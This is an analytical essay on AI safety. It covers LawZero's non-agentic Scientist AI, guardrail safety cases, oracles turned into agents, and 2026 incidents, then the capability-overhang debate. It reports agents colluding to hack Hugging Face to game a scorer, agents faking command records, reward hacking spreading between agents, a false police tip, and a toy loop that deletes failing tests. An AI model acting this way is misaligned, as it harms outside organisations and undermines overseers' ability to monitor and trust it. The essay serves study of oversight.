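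Here, an honest Predictor is one whose answers depend only on the prior, the data and the kinds of model it can consider, and not on the effects those answers would have. An honest Predictor can still be wrong if its data are poor or it runs out of computing power.

### Keeping facts apart from claims

Most text on the internet records what somebody chose to say. A language model that learns to continue this text also learns to repeat popular falsehoods and imitate people pursuing their own ends. To address this, LawZero proposes contextualisation, which rewrites the data before training. Measurements, program outputs and proofs remain statements of fact, while nearly everything else becomes a record that a particular source said something at a particular time. Such a record can be true even when the claim is false, as in Fornasiere and colleagues' example of Ptolemy saying that the Sun goes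 round the Earth.

The Predictor then has to work out whether each claim is true. Suppose it starts at 50% on whether an update fixes a login bug, and a careful engineer writes that it does. With made-up figures, say she would write this 80% of the time if the update worked and 30% of the time if it didn't. The new probability is

(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) ≈ 73%.

If a spam account posts the same sentence whether or not it is true, the two percentages are equal, and the probability that the sentence is true stays the same even after a thousand posts. But each copy in an ordinary language model's training data would make the model more likely to write the sentence.

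Another component, the Explainer, proposes statements that might account for what the Predictor has seen. Whenever a record reports a claim, the Explainer must include "the claim is true" among the possible explanations. This gives the Predictor practice with plain facts in subjects where the data consist almost entirely of opinion. The Explainer can also improve an answer by proposing several sets of intermediate statements, z₁ to z_K. The Predictor judges which of these statements are true and averages the results:

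Q(y | x) ≈ (1/K) × Σ Q(y | x, zₖ).

The user can then see these statements along with the probability. The Explainer can be inventive or even misleading, because the Predictor judges everything it proposes. This works only if the Predictor is neutral, which the training rules are meant to ensure.

### Training that ignores the effects of answers

Announcing a forecast can make it come true. For example, if a trusted system announced a 5% chance that a bank would fail, depositors might stay calm and the chance would be 5%. If it announced 99%, they might rush to withdraw their money, raising the chance to 99%. Both forecasts would be accurate, but the second would have a smaller expected squared error (0.0099 compared with 0.0475) because the outcome would be more certain. A developer who rewarded the system for low error on its announced forecasts would therefore be training it to start bank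 runs.

Bengio and colleagues therefore forbid any training signal that depends on the effects of deploying the Predictor's answers, whether those effects are actual, predicted or desired. The rule also stops developers from choosing between saved versions of the Predictor based on how their answers worked out in the world. Later results may go into the dataset for a new Predictor, but only as ordinary observations. A company might find the rule about saved versions especially hard to follow, since it would normally release the version its customers liked best.

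The Predictor still has to account for the effects of its answers, so its training includes questions like "what would the chance of failure be if the system announced q?", for different values of q. In the bank example, either 5% or 99% would be accurate once announced. Separate, inspectable code then chooses between them, perhaps by picking the less harmful one. Fornasiere and colleagues say that getting accurate answers to such hypothetical questions is an open problem.

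The formal version of the rule uses symmetry. Let σ be any way of swapping future events that leaves the past and the prior probabilities unchanged. A Predictor is consequence-invariant if

Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

for every such σ, so that it treats equally likely futures alike. The authors prove that the ideal posterior has this property. They also show what it rules out, using a number that moves up or down by one at each step while the system's forecasts nudge the odds. If up and down are mirror images, an invariant Predictor can't push the number towards +10 from every starting point, because it would have to push equally hard towards −10 from the mirrored positions. It could still hold the number at zero, which is its own mirror image. The property therefore excludes many possible goals but not all of them, and the authors concede that it is hard to verify by testing a system from outside.

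### LawZero's safety case

In July 2026, Bengio and colleagues released their safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. The designers first name a harmful event H, such as the system escaping human oversight. A filter called a guardrail then uses the Predictor to estimate how much each answer would raise the log-odds of H compared with giving no answer. The log-odds of an event with probability p are ln(p/(1−p)), so an answer that doubled the chance of harm from 1% to 2% would raise them by about 0.7. If the rise reaches a set threshold, the guardrail withholds the answer. A Predictor counts as dangerous if, even with the guardrail in place, its answers together raise the log-odds of H beyond an overall limit.

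To get past the guardrail, a dangerous Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way on many questions. The authors argue that few randomly initialised networks would do this by accident, and that training gives them no push in that direction. Their main theorem is

chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

R measures how common dangerous Predictors are before training. It is the largest share of dangerous networks in any group when the randomly initialised networks are grouped by training loss. C is an upper limit on the factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

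The proof takes only a few lines because it assumes that C exists. People will mostly disagree about how large C and R are, and according to the paper, neither can be computed directly in practice. To show how small R might be, the paper gives the example of a hypothetical guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that would cause severe harm only after making 100 mistakes about each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors would make any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that would make all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

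That tiny figure comes from treating the mistakes as independent. If 1% of Predictors had wrongly concluded that flattery is harmless, and this one error led to all 10,000 mistakes, R would be at least 1%. The theorem doesn't assume independence, and the authors acknowledge that their argument for a small R can fail if the training loss barely penalises the harmful errors. They leave estimating R for particular threats to future work. Until then, the theorem shows what someone would have to establish about a Scientist AI, but doesn't provide a figure for its risk.

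The argument also depends on a neutral prior and on informative data that nobody has chosen in order to cause harm. The guardrail must be adequate even when run with the ideal posterior. "Safe" here means safe according to that posterior, so even a perfect Predictor will miss a hazard if the data contain no sign of it. Readers who doubt that C is small can rely on a simpler result, that with enough computing power the Predictor approaches the posterior and becomes as safe as the posterior is. But that result applies only in the limit and doesn't cover the imperfect versions that people would use in the meantime.

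LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, concludes that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. That is too strong, because although more accurate harm estimates would improve the guardrail, withholding answers makes the system less useful. The announcement is clearer about what the safety case doesn't cover, including deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes and larger agents built on the Predictor.

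So far, the support for the safety case is mathematical and conceptual. The paper lists requirements for contextualisation but doesn't give a finished algorithm. Since the Predictor must be trained only on contextualised data, LawZero would have to train it from scratch instead of starting from an existing language model. According to the paper, experiments with adapted language models could still provide some evidence. The one experiment on LawZero's research page in November 2026 found that existing open models with 8 to 32 billion weights could detect, often perfectly, when researchers had disturbed their internal numbers. The result is relevant to whether a model might notice that it is being trained, but the experiment didn't test the Scientist AI.

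### Answers act through their readers

An oracle can't act directly, but it can still affect the world through the people who read its answers. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* lists several of Bostrom's worries about this. An oracle might manipulate its users into asking easier questions, or cause changes that make the world simpler to predict, as in the bank example. LawZero's training rule is a direct response to these worries. If it works, the Predictor gains nothing by manipulating anyone.

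Honest answers can still do damage. In *Dreams of Friendliness*, an earlier post, Yudkowsky asked whether an oracle would weigh the consequences of its answers as the questioner would, and warn of anything valuable that might be lost. Someone who asks for the cheapest way to rid a valley of mosquitoes could get a correct answer describing a method that also kills the fish. The guardrail would catch this only if the designers had defined killing fish as harm.

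Small risks can also add up. Suppose each of 1,000 answers raised the log-odds of a disaster by 0.01. Each answer could pass the guardrail, but if the increases simply accumulated, the chance of disaster would rise from 1% to 99.6%. Bengio and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest giving the whole system a risk budget to divide among its answers. Someone would then have to work out how the risks combine, which is much harder than judging one answer at a time.

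Having a person decide whether to act on each answer, as Karnofsky wanted, helps only while that person is paying attention. Gwern expects people to check less as they come to trust a tool. After an oracle has been right 500 times in a row, they probably won't review its next answer carefully.

### A short loop makes an oracle an agent

Karnofsky's distinction depends on what happens after the calculation, and a programmer can change that in a few lines. Suppose an engineer wants to automate bug fixing with a perfectly honest oracle. She writes a loop that repeats four steps:

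1. Get several possible commands from an ordinary language model.
2. For each one, ask the oracle for the probability that all the tests will pass within 20 commands if this command comes next.
3. Run the command with the highest probability.
4. Add the output to the record, and start again unless the tests have passed.

The table gives invented answers for the first round. Its last column answers an extra question that the loop doesn't yet ask.

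| Possible command | Chance that all tests pass within 20 commands | Chance that the engineer would object |
|---|---|---|
| Run the tests and read the errors | 70% | 1% |
| Rewrite the login code straight away | 45% | 8% |
| Delete the failing tests | 97% | 95% |

The loop deletes the tests. The oracle has no goals and its forecasts were all accurate, but the program as a whole has gamed its measure of success. The fault is in step 2, where the engineer asked about passing tests when she wanted working code.

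She can fix this by adding a rule that discards any command with more than a 10% chance of drawing an objection. The loop now runs the tests first. The errors point to a missing check, so in the next round a proper repair might score 92%. She now has a decent programming agent, with its goal and limits written in code she can read and change. The oracle therefore makes the agent safer, but it is still just as much an agent. Bengio and colleagues accept that a system built around their Predictor may be agentic, and leave the safety of such systems to later work.

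Restricting the questions wouldn't easily prevent this. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that a public version could accept only factual questions and refuse any about the behaviour of agents, with another copy of the system screening for harm. Read literally, this rule would allow the question that led to the deletion, because whether some tests will pass is a fact about software. But it would refuse the question that prevented the deletion, whether the engineer would object, because that is about how a person would behave.

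The oracle might even recommend that its owner turn it into an agent. *Tools want to become agents* describes asking a tool for the best realistic plan that uses the owner's resources. Those resources include the tool itself, which may be smarter and faster than anything else the owner has, so the best plan could well be to let it act.

### Could a strong predictor develop goals anyway?

Gwern thought the idea that a tool could contain something like an agent was mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3, trained only to predict text, could imitate one. LawZero's distinction between predicting an agent and being one is meant to address this problem. When a language model predicts the next line of a schemer's diary, it also writes that line, and a scaffold may then act on it. The Scientist AI would instead estimate the probability that the schemer wrote the line.

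*Aren’t AIs just tools?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AI systems tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. Its example is OpenAI's o1, which escaped its test environment to fix a broken test. This incident is good evidence about models trained to get results, as o1 was, but weaker evidence about a system whose training never rewards it for achieving anything.

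A subtler possibility is that a network learns to plan because planning helps with prediction. To forecast a grandmaster's next move, it may need to search for good moves itself, and this search could in principle come to serve a goal that shapes its other answers. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a process would either show up in the Explainer's written arguments or have to keep distorting many predictions in a consistent way. They expect such coordinated distortions to be extremely rare, and distorted predictions raise the training loss.

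The written arguments are only partly reassuring, because the Predictor can also answer directly, without the Explainer. Language models have needed to write down less of their reasoning as they have become better at prediction, so a very strong Predictor might reach its most important conclusions internally, even if it could produce a sound argument on request. The authors accept that beliefs a network can't put into words could stay hidden, and their reply on this point depends on the sizes of C and R, which haven't been measured. Still, a system that isn't rewarded for results lacks the best-documented source of unwanted goals, which is an advantage over today's agents.

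### Would anyone choose an oracle?

Gwern's main argument is that people will abandon tools for agents even if tools are safer. Part of this is economic. If a person who approves each decision takes up a share h of the total time, then even an infinitely fast AI can speed up the work by at most

1 / h.

If h is one half, the limit is a doubling. In high-speed trading, a firm that accepted this limit would lose to one that didn't. People also stop adding much as the AI improves. In "advanced chess", where people and programs play together, strong players at first chose most of the moves and later picked from the program's suggestions. By about 2007, Gwern writes, players increasingly won because their human opponents made mistakes, including mouse slips.

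He also argues that agents will be more intelligent. An agent can act as a tool by only answering questions, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool. An agent can also choose which data to study, which experiment to run and how long to think about a problem. The Scientist AI is deliberately designed without much of this ability. Fornasiere and colleagues explain that if two theories fit the existing data equally well, the system averages over them instead of looking for an experiment to decide between them.

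Karnofsky's partial answer was that a tool can report what further data would help and leave people to collect it. This is slower, but the tool doesn't necessarily end up with less information. The delay hardly matters for a question about drug safety, where a trial takes years anyway, but it matters a great deal for debugging software, where an agent can run a hundred experiments in an hour. Companies have turned their language models into agents, as Gwern predicted, and these agents have done especially well at programming.

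Oracles may also help agents advance. *LLMs as a planning overhang* warns that systems which only make plans could accelerate dangerous agents once somebody builds such agents. Anyone with the engineer's loop could get a better agent by plugging in a better oracle on the day it came out.

The Scientist AI could still be useful without replacing agents, though. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, the 2025 proposal by Bengio and others, recommends putting a non-agentic guardrail over agents if society builds them anyway. A company could keep its agent and have the Predictor estimate the harm from each action before the agent takes it. The Predictor could do this much faster than a human reviewer, so the time limit in Gwern's argument would matter much less. But the Predictor would have to recognise harm in the plans of an agent that might be more capable than it is, and the company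 would have to accept that false alarms would block some of its agent's best ideas.

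## Can more capable agents raise the risk even when their reasoning is readable?

Companies have built agents rather than oracles that only answer questions, and much of the hope for overseeing these agents depends on reading what they write. Even if every agent set out its real reasons in plain English, critics of advancing agents would still have an argument, because each gain in ability gives an agent more ways to do damage.

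Reading an agent's reasoning can reveal a problem, but someone still has to fix it. Agents produce far more text than people can read, and an agent may act before a reviewer gets to the relevant line. A malicious user can also direct an agent to do harm even when its reasoning is perfectly clear. Capable agents also speed up AI research, including the work of building their successors. Events in 2026 tested several of these claims.

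### Half the rate, five times the use

The harm that agents do in a month is roughly

N × p × (1 − d) × h.

N is the number of tasks, p is the chance of a serious violation on each task, d is the share of violations that someone stops in time, and h is the average harm from violations that aren't stopped. Readable reasoning raises d. It may also lower p over time, as developers learn from what they read. Greater ability tends to raise N because people give more capable agents more work. It also tends to raise h because those agents can reach and change more things.

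Suppose an agent handles 1 million tasks a month and commits a serious violation on one in 10,000, which makes 100 violations. Its successor has half the rate but five times the use:

5,000,000 × 1/20,000 = 250.

Each task is now safer, but the number of violations has risen from 100 to 250. If nobody was stopping any before, developers would now have to stop 60% of them to get back to 100. If readable reasoning let them stop 90%, only 25 would remain. Readable reasoning can therefore more than offset the growth in use, but only if somebody acts on what it shows.

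Some evidence suggests that p has been falling. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, lists a total failure rate of 0.8% on one test, down from 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5. In a test of destructive behaviour in Claude Code, where testers had already written the start of the model's response, the rate was 18–25%, compared with 40–48% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic's monitoring found the model getting around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its outputs, but a billion outputs could still include nearly 100,000 cases.

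The rate also depends heavily on the task. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a hacking exercise in which a later model, Mythos 5, took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the model's cybersecurity safeguards. These figures are a good reason not to apply a low average rate to difficult, unusual work. They can't show that Mythos 5 is worse than Mythos Preview, because the tests were so different.

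### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. Each agent was meant to be isolated from the others. Many of the exercises seem to have been impossible, and no model had solved 198 of the 898. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and posted more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into its production systems and copied private code.

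The agents had written down their reasons. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, they most often joined the attack to learn how the exercises were scored, so that they could trick the scorer. They thought the scorer would check how they had obtained each answer, although OpenAI's version did not. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task, but most joined anyway, including more than 90% of the 533 that were already active on the board. Readers discussing the summary on LessWrong noticed one agent that identified the activity as malicious and stayed out of it.

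Nobody read this reasoning in time. OpenAI had mostly monitored the chains of thought of its internal programming agents, not those in research tests like this one. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company didn't know its agents were attacking anyone. It found the connection on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in.

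A warning in June had alerted OpenAI to part of the problem, but staff misjudged how serious it was, which may be more worrying than the lack of monitoring. On 27 June, a security tool flagged unusual activity, and staff traced it to agents in the same exercises, which were already using a message board. The on-call team advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July, after the agents' activity crashed an internal service, OpenAI took the service offline and found that agents had gained administrator access to it. The exercises resumed on 7 July, and agents set up a new board the next day.

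OpenAI believes that its current monitoring of reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The company is judging its own system in hindsight, but the estimate is plausible because the agents were so open about what they were doing. An alert that quotes a plan to attack another company is also much harder to dismiss than one about unusual network traffic.

Afterwards, METR and Redwood used the reasoning to work out why the agents acted as they did, which would have been hard to infer from their actions alone. In some ways, the reasoning was even more reliable than the record of those actions, because in about 7% of the transcripts agents had made it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. The deceptions were small, obvious tests of the technique, and the agents showed little interest in disguising their chains of thought. OpenAI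 also searched the reasoning from earlier training and found that cheating and unauthorised probing had become more common, sometimes because this behaviour had earned rewards.

Greater ability contributed to the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. Agents with more room to reason were more likely to join the message board, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there were among the 198 that no model had solved. Persistence helps an agent fix a difficult bug, but on an impossible task it can lead the agent to look for ways around the rules. Together, the agents also achieved things that METR thinks even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have done alone.

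A better scaffold, however, seems to help a great deal. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI gave its models the scaffold and standing instructions from Codex, its programming product, in place of the sparse prompts it uses for research. The models' tendency to break into systems outside the task fell by more than 99%. This is good evidence for Christiano's view that the readable part of an agent can make it safer. It also means the July attack is a poor guide to how often ordinary customers' agents would do such things.

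### Cheating that survives rejection

The attack was one complicated event, so it is hard to tell how much the agents influenced one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested such influence directly in 17 preregistered experiments (their plans were fixed in advance) with 20,111 agents and six frontier models. The agents received programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. They could submit honest code, report the fault, or break their instructions by writing code that tricked the test.

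In many of the experiments, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code, marked as accepted or rejected.

| Situation | Share of agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Record contains only honest work | 4% |
| Record contains a teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| Record contains a cheat, nearly always rejected by an AI reviewer | 34% |
| New problem with an empty record, after seeing an accepted cheat on the last problem | 70% |
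| New problem with an empty record, after an empty record on the last problem | 32% |
| Network of 256 agents, no neighbour cheating | 2% |
| Network of 256 agents, at least one neighbour cheating | 44% |

The AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated themselves. The rejected cheats stayed in the record, where they showed other agents how to cheat. Deleting rejected work instead of just labelling it would be a sensible precaution.

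Agents also cheated when they had no example to copy. In teams with an empty record, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions saying that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted. Anyone could have read that sentence, but few people would have guessed that it would lead to cheating. With the sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with four of 68 team agents without it.

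In their reasoning, many agents cited the earlier acceptance, and one wrote that "past team records suggest this approach was deemed acceptable". Vaid put more weight on experiments that changed only the label on the cheat, because written reasoning can leave out the real cause. In one experiment, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%.

Christiano liked the idea of agents passing ordinary English between their parts because people could inspect it. These experiments suggest that bad behaviour can spread through the same shared text, but good behaviour can too. When one agent in a team cheated on work that nobody had marked as accepted, 61 of 80 others did the same. After one honest agent posted a warning, only 12 did, and after two warnings only two did. Once the record showed the cheat as accepted, a warning had much less effect, and 82%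 of agents still cheated.

The results also varied between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Even among models that did cheat, the spread was limited. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's written notes, it cheated on a new problem 39% of the time, close to the 32% rate for agents that had never seen a cheat. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments and used only programming tasks, so the results can't show how often such outbreaks would start in a real company.

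### Too much text and too little time

METR's team had about 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face attack, many millions of tokens long. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits, mostly on AI agents that read the transcripts for them. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5% of the attackers, and wrote well over 1,000 pages of analysis.

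The investigators had trouble checking this work. One analysis agent described a harmful change that an attacker had proposed to Hugging Face's code, but didn't make clear that the change was malicious and came with a misleading description. Another agent reviewed that account and suggested it might have exaggerated the problem, since other agents on the message board had approved the change. METR saw no sign that its analysis agents were lying, but wasn't confident that it would have noticed if they were. Even so, the team couldn't have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI.

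Anthropic had to search even more text. In July, the company searched roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking exercises. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed some transcripts, which the company found in August, and that they contained a fourth case, from January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant. Reviewing those 9.2 million at five minutes each would take one person more than 380 years of full-time work.

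According to GovTech, neither Anthropic nor the affected organisations noticed the first three cases at the time. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the system it had entered was real and continued anyway. Anyone watching for that recognition would have had an obvious reason to stop the run.

Automatic monitors can read everything, but people still have to deal with the monitors' mistakes. In the earlier example of 5 million tasks and 250 violations, a monitor that catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the other tasks would raise about 225 real alerts and 5,000 false ones, so fewer than one alert in 20 would be real. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion worried that coordination between agents might not show up in any single transcript, and that staff would see only summaries written by other models. Another thought the volume was manageable if companies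 monitored far more of their agents' reasoning.

Monitoring can also be too slow to prevent harm. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something concerning. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they should pause the activity. An hour would have been fast enough in July because the attack took days, but it would be far too slow for an action that takes seconds.

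On 18 July, in a small incident that was over quickly, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about a real unsolved murder. Anthropic had told the model to make up and perform example tasks on random web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the model's claim to have seen "someone matching the description", although the page contained no description. The model's instructions forbade purchases, new accounts and anything destructive, but did not mention forms.

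The tip was in plain English, and Anthropic had a log of the test. But Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that the company didn't find the tip until 28 September, more than ten weeks later. The police had marked it as spam and never investigated. Reading the log helped Anthropic discover and disclose the incident, but came too late to prevent it.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups this case with others in which Claude exploited a software flaw, reached restricted data or got around limits on a tool. The company judged that all of them had minimal effects. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that most involved "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task. People could have recognised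 that pattern from the model's actions, even without a chain of thought.

The best safeguard against fast agents is to check each action before it happens. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that does this. When a model tries to escape a test or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The classifier might not have stopped the police tip, though, because Anthropic had sent the model to real websites on purpose. The company has since switched off live internet access for all its internal tests until it is confident in its monitoring. This is much safer, but it removes some of the ability that makes an agent useful.

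### When the user is the problem

None of these incidents involved a user who wanted to cause harm. If a user did want to, a perfectly readable agent would explain how it was carrying out the user's wishes. A monitor looking for hidden goals would find none, and one comparing the agent's actions with its instructions would find that they matched.

Readable reasoning still helps if the company running the model monitors it for misuse, because the company can then refuse the request or suspend the account. But an attacker who downloads an open-weight model and runs it privately may be the only person who sees the reasoning. In that case, readable reasoning mostly helps the attacker, who can use it to correct the agent's mistakes.

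OpenAI expects criminals and other attackers to use groups of agents deliberately, and considers this a credible near-term threat. The July attack makes this more plausible, because the agents broke into a real company without anyone directing them to. It doesn't show how much damage a malicious user could do. Defenders can also use similar agents to find and repair weaknesses first. The outcome then depends on who has the stronger agents and how quickly organisations can make repairs, and readable reasoning has little effect on either.

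### Agents that help build their successors

Agents can also add to the risk by doing their jobs well. In a risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that its staff used the model heavily for programming and generating data. Such work can speed up the development of the next model even if the agent is honest and hides nothing. An agent could make pre-training more efficient and explain clearly how it did so, yet still help produce a successor that needs to write down less of its reasoning.

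Anthropic did not think Mythos Preview had dangerous, coherent goals of its own, though it had seen some willingness to take misaligned actions to complete tasks. One risk it considered was that a model might alter the results of safety research. Readable reasoning would help catch such sabotage, but it wouldn't address the risk from honest work that makes the next model stronger.

The incidents of 2026 don't measure how much agents speed up AI research, or whether safety research gains as much as other AI research. They do suggest that safety research benefits, since METR relied on agents to investigate the Hugging Face attack. An investigator writing for the blog Planned Obsolescence called the attack "a major warning shot" that might be the last. If so, it was somewhat useful to see it while the agents still explained themselves in words people could read.

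## Does faster progress on agents now mean slower progress later?

Agents that help build their successors seem bound to leave people less time to prepare, but in his 2023 post, Christiano argued that slower progress later would make up for some of the lost time. Companies were spending billions of dollars on larger language models, and he worried about what would happen if they spent only millions on building agents from those models. That would leave an overhang of unused ability, which he compared to dry tinder. Once agents began to look profitable, investors would rush to use that ability, and by then the underlying models would be far stronger.

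If people worked on agents early, they would make the easy improvements while models were still weak. Later investors would find fewer easy improvements left, so agents would advance more slowly in the years when they were becoming dangerous.

### Half a day back

Christiano put rough numbers on this. Suppose that speeding up agents by one day now slows later progress enough to return c days, and that each returned day is worth v of today's days. The net value, in today's days, is

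c × v − 1.

The 1 is the day lost to the speed-up. Christiano guessed that c was 0.5 and v was 2, which gives zero. On his central guesses, then, the overhang argument cancels the usual reason not to speed up agents but gives nobody a reason to do so. He was open to any value of c from 0 to 0.9, and the result changes a lot over that range.

| c | Net value if v = 2 | What c assumes |
|---|---|---|
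| 0.9 | +0.8 | The improvements are so quick and obvious that late investors would almost catch up |
| 0.5 | 0 | Late investors would make up half of the lost progress |
| 0.2 | −0.6 | Most of the early gain lasts, for instance because other people build on it |

Faster progress on agents now can mean slower progress later, because agents also depend on chips, trained engineers and stronger models. Suppose better scaffolds bring next year's agents forward by a year but, because of these limits, dangerous agents arrive only six months sooner. People then have six months less before dangerous agents arrive, but six months more to work with fairly strong agents.

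Setting v at 2 assumes that this later time is twice as useful. Christiano expected researchers to learn more from real failures than from imagined ones, and governments to respond mainly to what AI could already do. The attack on Hugging Face supports his view, because nobody in 2023 could have studied agents organising themselves on that scale. But extra time helps only if people use it, and OpenAI's staff misjudged the warning they had in June.

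A footnote in the post gives a constraint on c that may matter more than the central guesses. If everything in AI moved forward by one day, every future system would arrive one day sooner, with no later slowdown to offset the speed-up. So c must average zero across all kinds of progress, and it can be positive for agents only if agents are more neglected than most other work. Where investment is already heavy, c may be negative, meaning that a speed-up now makes later progress faster too.

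### When does using up an overhang help?

Five months before Christiano's post, the AI safety company Conjecture had argued against this kind of reasoning in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), objecting that using up an overhang just means discovering new capabilities sooner. Its example was chain of thought. For a few years, Conjecture wrote, few people knew the trick outside a small circle around AI Dungeon, a text adventure game. Once the idea became public, companies trained their models to use it. Conjecture thought the slow spread had held back progress considerably.

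Christiano doubted that the delay had mattered. He thought the trick became popular once models were good enough to benefit from it, and he later pointed out that people had found it independently several times within two months of GPT-3's release. If he is right, c is high for ideas like this one, because many people will find them as soon as they are useful.

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, replied that Conjecture had merely restated the other side's view. People who want to use up overhangs already accept that doing so brings capabilities forward, but they claim it also has a benefit. In terms of the formula, Conjecture had explained the 1 but had not yet addressed c.

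Its point about money does bear on c. A more impressive agent attracts investment to the whole field, including chips and larger models. If somebody builds a data centre a year sooner as a result, progress speeds up well beyond agents, and slower progress later offsets less of the speed-up.

Another commenter, who worked at OpenAI, tried to say when closing an overhang is clearly good. Someone must be almost certain to close it eventually, and closing it early must have no further effect on capabilities. In particular:

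- nobody spends more, or spends sooner, because of impressive demonstrations;
- having longer to experiment with the better systems doesn't lead to new insights;
- the overhang isn't the only thing holding back AGI.

The commenter imagined a button in a world where AGI is exactly X years away. Pressing it makes X/2 years of research happen instantly. Research then stops for the next X/2 years and resumes as if nobody had pressed the button. All the lost time comes back, so c is 1 and the net value is v − 1. The commenter later withdrew the claim that closing an overhang is good only under such conditions, and claimed only that the benefit is usually much smaller than the harm.

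Agents after 2023 probably met the requirement that someone would close the overhang anyway, but they failed the investment requirement because good early results drew more money into reinforcement learning.

Christiano and the commenter disagreed more sharply about what would follow if a good scaffold were all GPT-4 needed to become transformative. The commenter thought building one sooner would obviously be bad. Christiano thought his argument would then be stronger, because the most urgent task would be to notice the overhang and stop building larger models. That holds only if noticing the danger makes companies slow down.

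### Work that can't be hurried

A returned day is worth double only for work that goes faster with more people or better systems to study. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in 2022 that some of the most important safety work doesn't speed up this way. In his hypothetical example, aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can do 900 of them in parallel, in chunks of five years. The other 100 form four chunks of 25 years each, and nobody can finish a chunk any sooner.

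On Soares's argument, if AGI is 26 years away, bringing it forward by two years would be fatal, even if the parallel work gets finished in exchange. He had in mind problems that require new concepts, as general relativity did. One person may need years of quiet thought to solve such a problem, and the next generation may have to rebuild the result.

A day of serial work is worth the same whenever it comes, so v equals 1 and the net value is c − 1, which is negative unless all the lost time comes back. If half the value of safety work is serial, the other half needs a v of 3 to keep the average at Christiano's 2. Christiano rejected the premise and complained that Soares had offered no real evidence for it. The investigations and monitoring studies of 2026 were mostly work that more people, or more agents, could speed up. But people have to notice a missing concept before they can work on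 it, so the work researchers have finished is weak evidence of how much serial work remains.

### Does a small gain snowball?

Conjecture also argued that early gains compound. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* has a chart in which a slight early rise in an exponential curve makes a lethal AI arrive much sooner. In the comments, Conjecture's side gave the example of a discovery that attracts $2 billion of investment, with that investment then growing by 20% a year.

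After ten years that money has grown to about $12.4 billion, but everyone else's money has grown at the same rate. If the field started with $100 billion (an invented figure), the discovery puts it 2% ahead, and ten years later it is still 2% ahead, with $632 billion instead of $619 billion. At this growth rate, a 2% lead equals about 40 days of growth, both at the start and ten years later.

In general, if ability doubles every T months, a gain of a fraction g brings every later threshold forward by

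T × log₂(1 + g).

For a 10% gain, the shift is log₂(1.1), or about 0.14, doubling times. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, that is about 15 days, whether the field would otherwise have crossed the threshold next spring or in 2030.

Shah made this point in 2023, writing that with exponential growth "there is nothing to be gained by thinking about compounding". He argued that an advance shortens the time left by however long the rest of the field would have taken to make it. He also noted that the "small" increase in Conjecture's chart was equivalent to a third to a half of the time left before catastrophe. The OpenAI commenter agreed that a sudden doubling brings the deadline forward by only one doubling time.

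Shah was right about the arithmetic, but Conjecture had a fair point that small gains by many people add up. Twenty separate gains of 10% would take away 300 days.

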